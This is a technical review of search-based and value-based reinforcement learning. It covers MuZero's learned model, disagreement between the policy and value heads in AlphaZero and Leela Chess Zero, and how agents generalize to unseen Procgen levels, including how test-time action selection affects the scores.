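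For longer searches with more moves, the method divides its simulations into rounds and drops half of the remaining candidates after each round. With 16 candidates and 200 simulations, four rounds leave one move. The programs matched the best existing results in Go, chess and Atari games and were much stronger than earlier programs when they trained with few simulations. Danihelka and colleagues say AlphaZero's original rules work well when there are many simulations.

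### MuZero's imagined states

AlphaZero needs a program that contains the rules of the game, so that it can work out the position after each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed this requirement. Their agent, MuZero, learns its own model from experience, using three functions:

s⁰ = h(past observations)

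(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's function h turns what the agent has seen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Given a hidden state and an imagined action, g predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The function f gives a policy prior and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. MuZero doesn't have to reconstruct the board or the screen, because its hidden states only have to be useful for predicting rewards, values and policies.

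The search works as before, except that a simulation l steps deep now estimates the return from the root as

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero's model by unrolling it for five imagined steps and comparing its predictions with what happened in the recorded game. Reward, value and policy each have a separate loss. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari games, it is the sum of several real rewards and a later value estimate from the search, so it is bootstrapped.

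Atari scores have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales its Q-values to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest Q-values in the tree. Doubling every predicted reward and value would therefore leave its moves unchanged. Unlike AlphaZero's search, MuZero's search inside its model does not stop at the end of a game, and it always uses the predicted value instead of the actual result. A random value head would therefore affect MuZero's play even one move from the end of a game.

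The learned model can also make the search pursue the wrong goal. After the coin in the corridor moves to cell 2, a search agent in cell 3 with a correct simulator would calculate that a step left earns 10. Its old value estimates would make a step right worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it would go left. MuZero searches with its learned model instead. If that model still predicts that the reward is at the right-hand end, left is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 and right is worth 9, so MuZero goes right. Running more simulations would not help, because they all use the same model.

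### Which outputs affect the move

The value head affects the choice of move through its estimates for later positions in the search tree. Its estimate for the current position does not affect the scores of the moves at the root, because the backup step updates only the moves along the path. A researcher who records v for the current board during a game is therefore recording a number that does not help choose that move, apart from any rule for resigning.

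| Output | With a search of many simulations | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| Value head, positions inside the tree | Constitutive | Not used |
| Value head, current position | Does not affect the choice of move | Does not affect the choice of move |
| MuZero's predicted rewards | Constitutive | Not used |
| Policy head | Guides the search | Chooses the move |

### The same network without search

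A designer can also run the trained network once and play the move with the highest prior. The weights are the same, but the value head's output no longer affects the choice of move. In the example, the network alone would play A. A search with one simulation would also play A, because it evaluates the position after A but has no further simulations that could use the result.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much search helps a trained MuZero by varying the number of simulations. In Atari games, it played well with one simulation, when it chose moves using the policy network alone. Its scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then leveled off. In Go, it kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those it had trained with. They suggest that the policy had learned to reproduce the benefits of search by the end of training, and that the model was less accurate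 in Atari games than in Go.

Other results also suggest that search can matter more in training than in play. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick et al., 2020) tested MuZero on control tasks, Atari, puzzles and small-board Go, and found that planning helped most during training, by producing better targets and data. The agent in *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka et al., 2021) learns a model as an extra training task but acts directly from its policy network, and it matched MuZero's performance on Atari.

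A designer can also add search to a network trained without it. Tamassia and Böhmer note that the search works with any policy and value network, including one trained with PPO. The PPO critic then helps choose actions without any change to its weights, as in PPO-MCTS for language models.

The value head also becomes less accurate when search is turned off. AlphaZero's value head learns from games in which both players searched before every move, so it predicts results between players of that strength. If the policy head then plays without search against an opponent that still searches, it will probably win less often than the value head predicts. The gap should be larger in Go than in most Atari games, because search improves MuZero's play more in Go.

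## How often the policy and value heads of search agents disagree

AlphaZero's training loss has no term that makes the policy and value heads agree, so the extent of their disagreement has to be measured. The two outputs are hard to compare directly because the policy head gives a probability for every move, while the value head gives a single number for a position. Researchers therefore run the value head on the position after each legal move and check whether the move it favors is the one the agent plays.

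### A divergence measured in solved games

Grupen and colleagues appear to have made the first systematic measurement of this kind. They turned the value estimates into move probabilities with a softmax:

π_v(a|s) = exp(v(s_a)) / Σ exp(v(s_b)), summed over all legal moves b

Here s_a is the position after move a, and v is its estimated value for the player choosing the move. They then compared these probabilities with π, the share of search visits each move received:

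divergence = Σ π(a|s) ln(π(a|s) / π_v(a|s)), summed over all legal moves a

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the earlier two-move example, A had a prior of 0.8 and a value of −0.2, and B had a prior of 0.2 and a value of 0.5. The softmax over the values gives B a probability of 0.67, however long the search runs.

| Simulations | Share of visits to B | Divergence |
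|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1.10 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 0.004 |
| 800 | 95.1% | 0.24 |

After two simulations, the search has followed the prior to A even though the value estimates favor B, and the divergence between the search policy and a softmax over those estimates is large. After 800 simulations, the search and the value estimates both favor B, but the divergence is higher than it was after eight. This happens because the search can put most of its weight on one action, while a softmax over numbers between −1 and 1 cannot.

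Equally good moves raise the divergence further. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw under perfect play, so a flawless value head would give each of the nine moves a probability of 1/9. If the search put all its visits on the center square, the divergence would be ln 9 = 2.20, even though neither head had made a mistake. A large divergence may mean that the heads disagree, or only that the search chose one of several equal moves.

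Grupen and colleagues studied ordinary tic-tac-toe, a version on a 4-by-4 board, and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so a program can compute a position's true result under perfect play. They checked every legal position in ordinary tic-tac-toe. The agent soon played optimally, but its value head confidently predicted a loss in some winning positions. In many of these, the policy head still picked the winning move.

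The value error is a squared difference with a maximum of 4. The reported figures imply that it was above 3 in about 4% of all legal positions. It was highest in positions the agent had rarely or never visited during training.

The larger games have too many positions to check one by one, so the researchers looked for bad ones. They had a trained agent play 100,000 games against itself and forced it to choose the move its search had visited least. From these games they collected the late positions in which the value error was above 1. With estimates between −1 and 1, this can happen only if the position is really won or lost and the estimate has the wrong sign. These are the averages over those positions, for AlphaZero and for the modified version they proposed:

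| | 4×4 tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Positions found | 10,241 | 52,768 |
| Divergence, AlphaZero | 1.41 | 0.975 |
| Divergence, modified version | 0.327 | 0.425 |
| Value error, AlphaZero | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| Value error, modified version | 1.20 | 1.29 |

An estimate of −0.62 in a won position would give an error of 2.63. If the search had put all its visits on one move, a divergence of 1.41 would mean the value estimates gave that move a probability of 0.24. These averages come from positions the researchers selected for their value errors, so they show how bad the disagreement gets but not how common it is.

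### Sometimes acting from the value head

In the modified version, the agent sometimes draws its training moves from the softmax over the value estimates instead of from the search. Training also stores an extra copy of each position, rotated, reflected or with the two players' pieces swapped. It uses the copy whose value estimate differs most from the original's, because a correct value head would give the two consistent values.

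On the selected positions, the changes cut the divergence by 76% in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and by 56% in Connect Four. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the share of positions with an error above 3 fell to 0.6%. The modified agent needed no more training than AlphaZero, and in Connect Four it learned faster.

Grupen and colleagues argue that the two heads come to agree because the agent may have to act from either of them. But the training loss has not changed, so the changes must work through the games the agent plays. The softmax over values makes the best move at most 7.4 times as likely as the worst, so moves drawn from it are quite random. They probably lead to many positions that the search would have avoided, and the value head then learns the true results of those positions.

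An AlphaZero agent that gained wider experience by starting its training games from random positions learned nearly perfect values in ordinary tic-tac-toe, but its divergence was higher than the standard agent's. Grupen and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. The measure itself would also produce this result, because many tic-tac-toe positions have several equally good moves.

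The experiments used small networks, with two or four residual blocks and layers 128 units wide, and short searches of 25 or 50 simulations per move, compared with 800 for AlphaZero in chess. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on a full-sized chess or Go program.

### Why good play hid the errors

An agent can play tic-tac-toe perfectly with a faulty value head because its search corrects many of the errors. Near the end of a game, even 25 simulations reach finished games, and the search scores these by their actual results. The agent's good moves also keep it away from the unusual positions in which its value head is worst, but an opponent who plays strangely can lead it into them. Grupen and colleagues suspect that this is how simple tricks that an amateur could counter have beaten professional-level Go programs, but they did not test the idea on Go.

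An agent with strong results can still make errors in its moves. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared an AlphaZero agent's Connect Four moves with those of a perfect solver. In 60 games against itself, the agent chose a best move 78.5% of the time with its search running. Every game contained a mistake, and the first mistake came within the first two moves on average. The agent also found a best move in only 33 of 56 positions produced by random legal moves. The solver scores faster wins above slower ones, so some of these mistakes may still have been winning moves.

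Kong and colleagues then trained the policy head on the solver's best moves as an extra target, without changing the value targets or the search procedure. The agent's match with the solver rose to 84.9% in full games and to 43 of the 56 random positions. In Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a grid, the same change brought the agent from 47.4% to perfect play in all 60 games on a 10-by-11 board. This suggests that the policy head was a large part of the problem, though the value head may also have improved because the better policy led to different training games.

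### A chess network that drops the winning move

In Grupen and colleagues' examples, the policy head is often right and the value head wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the reverse in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program trained by AlphaZero's method. Its network has about 95 million parameters, with fifteen shared layers that feed both a policy head and a value head.

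Sandmann and colleagues used chess puzzles, which are positions with one clearly winning line. They passed the activations of each layer through the policy head to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them. They kept only puzzles in which the network, given the first move, assigned each of its later winning moves a probability above 50%.

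They then ran the value head on two positions for each puzzle, the one after the winning move and the one after the move the policy head preferred. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the position after the winning move had the higher estimated chance of winning. An agent that compared the two moves by value would have played the winning move in those puzzles instead of the policy head's choice. This is value-goal divergence in a trained network. It appears only when the value head evaluates the positions one move later, because its estimate for the puzzle position itself is a single number and cannot favor one move over another.

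The winning line gives up material in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of cases the policy head prefers a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favor safe moves. When they shifted the activations of one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The winning line is present inside the network throughout, and a probe could predict its third move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solves.

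The same shift gives a rough estimate of how common forgotten puzzles are. On a standard set of 10,000 puzzles, the policy head alone solves 88.6%. The shift solved 519 of the rest, which were 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, but it failed on 129 that the network had previously solved. These figures imply about 450 forgotten puzzles, or 4.5% of the set. Puzzles are unusually sharp positions, so the rate in ordinary games is probably lower.

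The training objective does not reward the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on each forgotten puzzle, on average 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. The policy head would have learned the right answer if these positions had come up in training, but they most likely never did. In a real game, the search starts from the policy head's poor prior and overcomes it if it runs long enough. When the researchers took the prior from the next-to-last layer instead, the engine found the winning move in these puzzles with less search.

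### Playing with one head at a time

Grupen and colleagues chose positions in which the value head was wrong, and Sandmann and colleagues chose positions in which the policy head was wrong. Neither study can therefore show which head is better overall. That comparison requires each head to play whole games on its own.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, included three versions of each such program in a chess tournament. One played the policy head's top move, another used only the value network, and the third used both with a search of 400 simulations. The ratings below are Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 76%.

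| Program | What chooses the move | Elo rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy head | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value head | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search with both | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy head | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value head | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Search with both | 2858 | 99.6% |

The value head plays better than the policy head in both programs. The usual formula gives AlphaZero's value head an expected score of about 78% against its policy head, and Leela's about 67%. This agrees with Neumann and Gros's view that the value head has the stronger influence on AlphaZero's play.

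The comparison is not quite even, however, because a player that relies on state values is already searching one move ahead. It has to use the rules of chess to generate the position after each legal move, about 30 on average, and evaluate every one. The policy head needs only one pass through the network.

The table is also consistent with the finding about forgotten puzzles. Both studies used Leela's T82 network and the same 10,000 puzzles, and the value head's solve rate is 7.3 percentage points higher than the policy head's. If the value head solves nearly all of the about 450 forgotten puzzles, they would account for more than half of that gap.

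Ruoss and colleagues' main experiment did not use reinforcement learning at all. They took ten million human games and had Stockfish, a conventional chess program, evaluate the positions. They then trained the same kind of network, a transformer, on one of three targets:

- **Moves.** The network predicts Stockfish's best move, and the agent plays the move with the highest probability.
- **State values.** The network predicts the chance of winning from a position, and the agent moves to the position that is worst for its opponent.
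- **Action values.** The network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move, and the agent plays the move with the highest prediction.

The move predictor doesn't estimate values, while the other two agents act only on their value estimates. Because all the labels come from Stockfish, the design separates how an agent chooses moves from how it learned, but not automatically from the amount of data. The same ten million games provide 15.3 billion action values but only about 530 million state values or best moves, so an action-value network has nearly 29 times as many labels.

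The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a tournament rating of 2299 without any search, almost the same as Leela's policy head at 2292. But it solved 95.4% of the puzzles, while the policy head solved 88.6%, so two players of about equal strength can differ a good deal in sharp positions. The action-value network chooses moves by comparing values, but that may not explain its better puzzle score, because the two networks also differ in size and training data.

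An agent that chooses actions by their estimated values ignores any differences those values leave out. Ruoss and colleagues labeled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took, so the labels give the agent no reason to prefer a checkmate in two moves to one in ten. In such positions, small prediction errors decide the move, as they do in a Q-learning agent with a small action gap.

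### What the network learns from its search

Search usually chooses the moves in training and in matches, so a strong result doesn't show how much the network itself has learned. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, separated the effect of search from what the network had learned in Go and in Gomoku, where players try to line up five stones. They added to the search a small program that recognizes urgent tactical moves, such as blocking a line that is about to win. The program changes only the prior at the root of the search tree, and its output never reaches the network's inputs or value head.

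The researchers switched this tactical module on or off during training and, independently, during testing, then counted how often the agent made a necessary defensive move. The table shows the strictest version of the module, which limits the search to urgent moves whenever there are any.

| Module in training | Module in testing | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Off | On | 100% | 99.4% |
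| On | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| On | On | 100% | 99.6% |

With the module off in testing, any improvement must come from the network's weights. Training with the module added about 13 points in Gomoku and 33 in Go. Switching the module back on added another 74 and 66 points, so most of the gain still came from the module. An ordinary test would compare the top row with the bottom one and show a gain of 86 points in Gomoku, though the network had learned only about 13 of them.

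The network learned almost as much from a milder version of the module, which favors urgent moves without excluding others. But what it learned carried over poorly to new patterns. In a separate Gomoku test with one training run per method, the strict module gave a 17.3-point advantage on familiar kinds of threat and only a 1.3-point advantage on patterns that had not appeared in training. With the module on, the agent answered 97% of the unfamiliar threats, so anyone who tested only the complete agent would have concluded that it generalized well.

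In Go, the policy head clearly learned part of the skill, as the total probability it gave to correct tactical moves rose from 0.003 to 0.240. In Gomoku, that probability rose only from 0.025 to 0.034, although the defensive response nearly doubled. Li and colleagues explain that the training changed which of several plausible moves ranked first, and the search magnified this small difference. The value head also influenced the moves, because they tested every agent with a search of 32 simulations, even when the module was off. Training with the module changes which games the agent plays and how they end, so the value head learns from different results. Some of the gain in Gomoku might therefore come from better value estimates, and the experiment does not separate this from the gain due to the policy head.

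The value head could also tend to overrate threatened positions once the module is removed, if it learns from games in which the module finds nearly every necessary defense. Li and colleagues did not measure this. Their agents were also weak, with the Go agents training on only about 1,300 games, and stronger agents might learn more from their search.

### When the maze changes

In all these games the rules stay the same and only the positions are unfamiliar to the agent. Tamassia and Böhmer changed the maze itself, and their results give some indication of which head failed where.

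Removing the prior helped in some mazes where only one hole had moved, so the old prior must have contributed to the failures there. When both holes had switched sides, the agent still failed without the prior, so the old value estimates were enough to make the search fail.

Tamassia and Böhmer's improved search does not allow a path to visit the same square twice. Without this rule, even a 512-node tree grown from a square near the second wall kept returning to the corner where the hole used to be. With it, the agent reached the goal using the same outdated value estimates, so the estimates did harm mainly because the search could keep revisiting the same squares.

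The study does not measure the errors of the two heads separately. The network's only inputs are the agent's row and column, so both heads give the same outputs for a square wherever the holes are. After the holes move, the policy head still points toward the old hole and the value head still gives high values to the squares around it. The two heads agree about as well as they did in training, but both are wrong. A low divergence between them therefore can't rule out that the agent is heading for the wrong place.

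## How value-based and policy-gradient agents generalize to unseen levels

Tamassia and Böhmer moved the holes in a single maze. Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games, tests agents on new layouts on a much larger scale, because a program generates every level from a number called a seed. Levels of the same game share their rules and goal but differ in layout, background and the position and appearance of objects. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and chooses among 15 actions. It usually trains on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps, and researchers then measure its average return on other levels from the same generator.

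Value-based agents did poorly on unseen levels for years. When Jiang and colleagues took up the problem in 2023, the best value-based agent was QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns for each action, and it was well behind methods that learn a separate policy. Additions to DQN that had worked on Atari did not always help on generated levels. A 2022 study of off-policy learning by Ehrenberg and colleagues found that prioritized replay, which trains on some stored steps more often than others, did not help.

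DQN's weakness shows up only when it has many levels to learn. Jiang and colleagues also trained DQN and PPO on a single level of each game. In the ten games where both made clear progress, they performed similarly on average, and DQN usually learned slightly faster. DQN can evidently handle the images, controls and rewards of these games, so its weakness must come from what changes when there are 200 levels instead of one.

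### Why values transfer less well than actions

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) begins with two levels of Ninja, a game in which the agent moves right until it reaches a goal worth 10. The opening screens show the agent, bombs and platform in the same places against different backgrounds. The best action is the same in both, but a PPO agent took 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. With γ = 0.99, the returns from the opening screens are therefore 7.94 and 6.11.

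To predict both numbers, a network has to recognize the level, because the two screens don't differ in anything that matters for playing the game. It can learn that a black background goes with 7.94 and a blue one with 6.11. Raileanu and Fergus found that a PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted a higher value for the shorter level. Background color doesn't help the network predict the value of a new level, because it has no effect on the level's length.

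Value-based agents can also make this kind of mistake. An error that raises all the Q-values of a state equally leaves the top action unchanged, but a Q-network has to learn the differences between levels and between actions from the same loss, and the differences between actions are much smaller. In the first Ninja level, going left for one step adds two steps to the route, which lowers the return from 7.94 to 7.78. The returns of the two levels differ by 1.83, about 12 times as much. Because the loss squares each error, the network can reduce it far more by memorizing how long each level is than by ranking the actions correctly.

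A PPO agent whose actor and critic share a trunk has a milder version of the same problem, since the critic's loss trains the trunk to encode features that identify levels. Raileanu and Fergus trained six PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each game. The agents with more training levels scored better on new ones, and their critics' prediction errors were larger. That correlation fits the explanation but does not prove it, because more levels are harder to memorize and also make training more varied, which could raise both the critics' errors and the scores without either causing the other.

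Within a single Ninja level, the critic's value estimate in the agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal. The network must therefore have encoded some information about how many steps remained, which a partial view of the level does not reveal. In the agent trained on 10,000 levels, the estimate no longer rose linearly.

### Keeping the critic's memory out of the policy

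Giving the critic a separate network is not enough to fix this. Raileanu and Fergus point to an earlier experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, in which agents with fully separate networks made no visible progress on many Procgen games, even on the training levels. The policy's gradient is sparse and noisy, and the critic's denser gradient had been training the shared layers to extract useful features from the screen.

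Cobbe and colleagues' solution, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), keeps the policy and value networks separate but periodically trains the policy network to reproduce the value network's estimates as a side task. Raileanu and Fergus argue that this side task leads the policy network to memorize levels again. In their method, DAAC, the policy network instead learns to predict the advantage of the action it just took, and a separate value network supplies the targets. Advantages depend much less on the level than values do. In the Ninja example, a step left has an advantage of −0.16 in the short level and −0.12 in the long one, while the values differ by 1.83.

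A second version, IDAAC, also tries to remove any sense of progress from the policy's features. A small extra network receives the features of two screens from the same episode and guesses which came first, and the policy network trains to make that guess impossible. The table gives average returns over all 16 games as a percentage of PPO's, from ten training runs:

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
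|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG scores higher than DAAC on the training levels but lower on new ones, as one would expect if PPG's policy network had memorized more. IDAAC's extra loss adds little on average, since IDAAC's lead over DAAC is much smaller than the variation between runs.

Raileanu and Fergus tested two further variants to find which part of DAAC matters. One kept the separate networks but trained the policy network to predict values. The other predicted advantages but left the critic in the shared network. Both did worse than DAAC on the four games tested, so keeping value-loss gradients out of the policy seems to matter. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theory of why predicting advantages helps.

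DAAC's critic still memorizes, and on the Ninja level its estimate rises in the same straight line as that of the PPO agent trained on 200 levels. DAAC's policy nevertheless does well on new levels. Garcin and colleagues likewise found that separating the networks left the actor with less information about the level and the critic with more. An actor can therefore generalize better than the critic that trained it.

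Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the critic's memorizing more than the sharing. They measured memorizing with stiffness, the cosine of the angle between the updates that two screens would make to the critic's weights. A cosine near 1 means that learning the value of one screen also improves the estimate for the other, while a negative cosine means it makes the other estimate worse. In PPG agents, average stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose towards 200. With a fixed budget of steps, more levels mean fewer samples of each, and the critic increasingly learned each screen separately.

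Moon and colleagues first tried to limit the critic's value estimates directly, either by penalizing large estimates or by lowering the critic's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995. Both changes improved the average score on training levels and on new ones. But in the game BigFish, the estimates stopped rising too early, and Moon and colleagues suspect that limiting them would eventually limit the agent.

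Their method, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), returns to a single shared network but trains the critic less often and on more data. While the policy learns, a penalty discourages changes in the critic's outputs. The critic then learns from all the stored experience at once, while another penalty discourages changes in the policy. Early in training, the critic's estimates lag behind the true values, which has much the same effect as a penalty on the estimates, but they catch up later. DCPG's critic was stiffer than PPG's, and its agents generalized better than those of earlier methods that learn no model of the game. Changing the critic's training schedule is therefore an alternative to separate networks for keeping critic training from harming the policy.

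As Jiang and colleagues point out, a Q-learning agent cannot use separate networks in this way because it has no policy apart from its Q-values. But when a screen's return differs from level to level, the agent can predict a range of returns instead of a single number. QR-DQN does this, and it scored higher than DQN on Procgen.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a Q-network performs worse because it isn't told which level it is in. They gave it the level number as an extra input, which would have let it learn each level separately. The network did no better, even on the training levels. The missing level number is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to learning the training levels, though memorized values could still hurt performance on new ones.

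### Agents that explore too little

Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that value-based agents explore too narrowly. In the 5-by-5 grid described earlier, Q-learning agents coped with a new starting corner only when a bonus favored actions they had rarely tried. The bonus is c√(ln t / N(s,a)), where t is the number of steps so far, N(s,a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and c sets the size of the bonus. These agents store their values in a table, which has no features to memorize, so their failure without the bonus can only come from their experience.

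In the same grid, policy-gradient agents did better from the new corner than Q-learning agents with random exploration, although their own exploration was simple. Jiang and colleagues suspected that this was because a policy-gradient update uses the return of a whole episode, so the agent learns about every state on the way from one good episode. One-step Q-learning passes a reward back only one state at a time, as it did in the corridor. To check, they trained Sarsa(λ), an on-policy method that learns Q-values but spreads each reward over the whole episode. It did better than both Q-learning with random exploration and policy gradients, though its results varied more between runs than those of the agents with the bonus and were worse on average. In this small test, part of the policy-gradient agents' advantage came from learning from whole-episode returns, which an agent that acts on Q-values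 can also do.

On Procgen, an agent cannot count its visits to each screen, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same one twice. Jiang and colleagues' method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), uses the disagreement between five value heads on a shared trunk to estimate how much the agent still has to learn. Each head predicts 200 quantiles of the return, the points that divide the return's possible values into equally likely ranges.

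Two heads with two quantiles each are enough to see how it works. Suppose both heads predict that an action will return either 2 or 8. The outcome is uncertain, perhaps because the level could be short or long, but the heads agree about it and more practice would not help. Now suppose the second head predicts 6 or 12. The heads differ by 4 on each quantile, which gives a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The spread between the quantiles is the same in both cases. EDE ignores that spread and explores where the heads disagree, by taking the action with the highest

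Q(s,a) + φ × (standard deviation between heads)

During training, 64 copies of the agent play at once, each with a weight φ on the exploration bonus that ranges from about 0.5 for the copy that explores least to 18 for the one that explores most. In the final test, the agent does not use the bonus and takes the action with the highest average Q-value, apart from 5% random moves.

EDE's median score was almost three times QR-DQN's, and its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) was more than twice as high. Its mean score was level with IDAAC's. Each training step takes about two and a half times as long as with QR-DQN. EDE's exploration bonus has to exclude uncertainty that more training cannot remove, since adding a bonus based on total uncertainty to an ordinary DQN lowered its score. Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE on BigFish alone, whereas the IDAAC results used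 settings chosen for each game.

The same kind of exploration also helped in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, scored 4.3%, and PPO scored 4.6%. Replacing Rainbow's exploration with EDE's raised its score to 11.7%. Crafter has no held-out levels, so the gain is in learning from many worlds at once, where DQN had fallen behind on Procgen.

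### Four games that resisted

EDE had a higher average return than PPO on new levels in eight of the 16 games and a lower one in the other eight. Some of its wins were large, such as 13.3 against 1.6 in Dodgeball and 22.1 against 3.7 in BigFish. It did worst in four games where the agent has to navigate a maze or tunnel for a long time, which Jiang and colleagues think requires long-horizon planning.

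| Game | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 2.2 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Heist | 7.2 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Maze | 5.7 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Miner | 1.1 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 8.4 |

In Miner, EDE barely learned to play the levels it trained on, so its low score on new levels can hardly be blamed on poor generalization. EDE had the same problem to a lesser degree in Chaser and Maze. In Heist, it did as well as PPO on the training levels but lost most of its return on new ones.

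The other methods may also often fail to learn. Jiang and colleagues compared seven algorithms, all based on PPO, and found that those that scored higher on a game's training levels usually scored higher on its new levels too. Even the best training scores were far below what is possible. So in many of these games, an agent's score on new levels mostly reflects how well it learned to play during training.

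### Unstable bootstrapping

Chen and colleagues take a different approach to Procgen, using an agent designed to prevent the inflated value estimates for rewarded actions described earlier. After a rewarded step, the learning target cannot use the same action again. One member of an ensemble picks the target's action and another estimates its value. The agent caps each target at the best return found in its own greedy play. It also resets a network layer when a few of that layer's weights grow disproportionately large.

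After training on 200 levels for 25 million steps, the 2026 agent earned these normalized scores on new levels. A score of 0 is the performance of a policy trained without seeing the screen, and 1 is roughly the best achievable play.

| | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

On this benchmark, Chen and colleagues compared their agent only with PPO, using scores from the original Procgen paper. Their result shows that a Q-learning agent can now beat a plain PPO baseline, but it doesn't show whether the agent has caught up with DAAC or DCPG.

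It is also a weak test of the bootstrapping explanation. Chen and colleagues removed individual parts of the agent on only four Atari games, and the rule against repeating a rewarded action clearly helped in just one, Alien. Like EDE, the agent combines an ensemble with quantile predictions, and averaging over an ensemble makes the ranking of actions steadier regardless of the targets. The two methods also succeed and fail on much the same games. Chen and colleagues report their largest gains in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where rewards are frequent, and say that Chaser, Heist and Maze remain hard. If one method fixed exploration and the other fixed bootstrapping, their results would more plausibly show different patterns. The similarity suggests that both agents benefit from something they share, or that one-step value learning fails on the hard games for a reason neither method addresses.

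### Which action the test records

A PPO agent outputs probabilities, and whoever tests it has to turn them into actions. The tester can draw each action at random according to the probabilities, as the agent did in training, or always take the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested the same trained PPO agents in both ways on 100 new levels of eight games and measured a uniformly random player on the same levels:

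| Game | Sampled actions | Most probable action | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 |
| FruitBot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |
| BigFish | 2.82 | 3.19 | 0.84 |
| CoinRun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Dodgeball | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| BossFight | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.09 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |

In Miner, networks scored five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, but the same networks scored about half as much as random play when they took their most probable actions. FruitBot agents did better with their most probable actions, so no single correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

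Keshari considers two reasons why always taking the most probable action can be worse than chance. One is that the agent may repeat a failing move forever. For example, an agent with a rock to its right might go right with probability 0.4, down with 0.35 and elsewhere with 0.25. Always taking the most probable action would make it push against the rock until time runs out, whereas sampling would make it try something else on 60% of its steps.

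The other possible explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 actions often have the same effect. If three actions all move the agent left and have a probability of 0.2 each, while up has 0.25, the agent goes left 60% of the time when it samples but goes up when it always takes the most probable action. Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. This changed the kind of action chosen on 38% of steps in Miner, but the return stayed below that of random play. The first explanation is therefore more likely, though the groups of equivalent actions were approximate and the test was not conclusive.

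These agents were also weak, averaging 0.19 on new levels on a scale where Chen and colleagues' PPO baseline scored 0.33. Keshari, an independent researcher, trained most of them for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual budget, with three runs for each of two network designs. A policy that has little randomness left gets nearly the same result under either rule, as in StarPilot, where the policies were the least random. Longer training would probably shrink some of the differences, but it did not remove the one in Heist, where the most probable actions still earned less than random play after 25 million steps.

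A value-based agent has little reason to sample its actions at test time. Its learning target assumes that it takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it is trained to act greedily. In Impoola, a 2025 codebase that Trumpp and colleagues wrote to test a new image encoder, the evaluation program samples actions for PPO and takes the action with the highest Q-value for DQN. Keshari found that policy-gradient agents always sampled their actions in eleven codebases that test agents on new Procgen levels. In nine of those codebases, the programmers had not explicitly chosen to sample.

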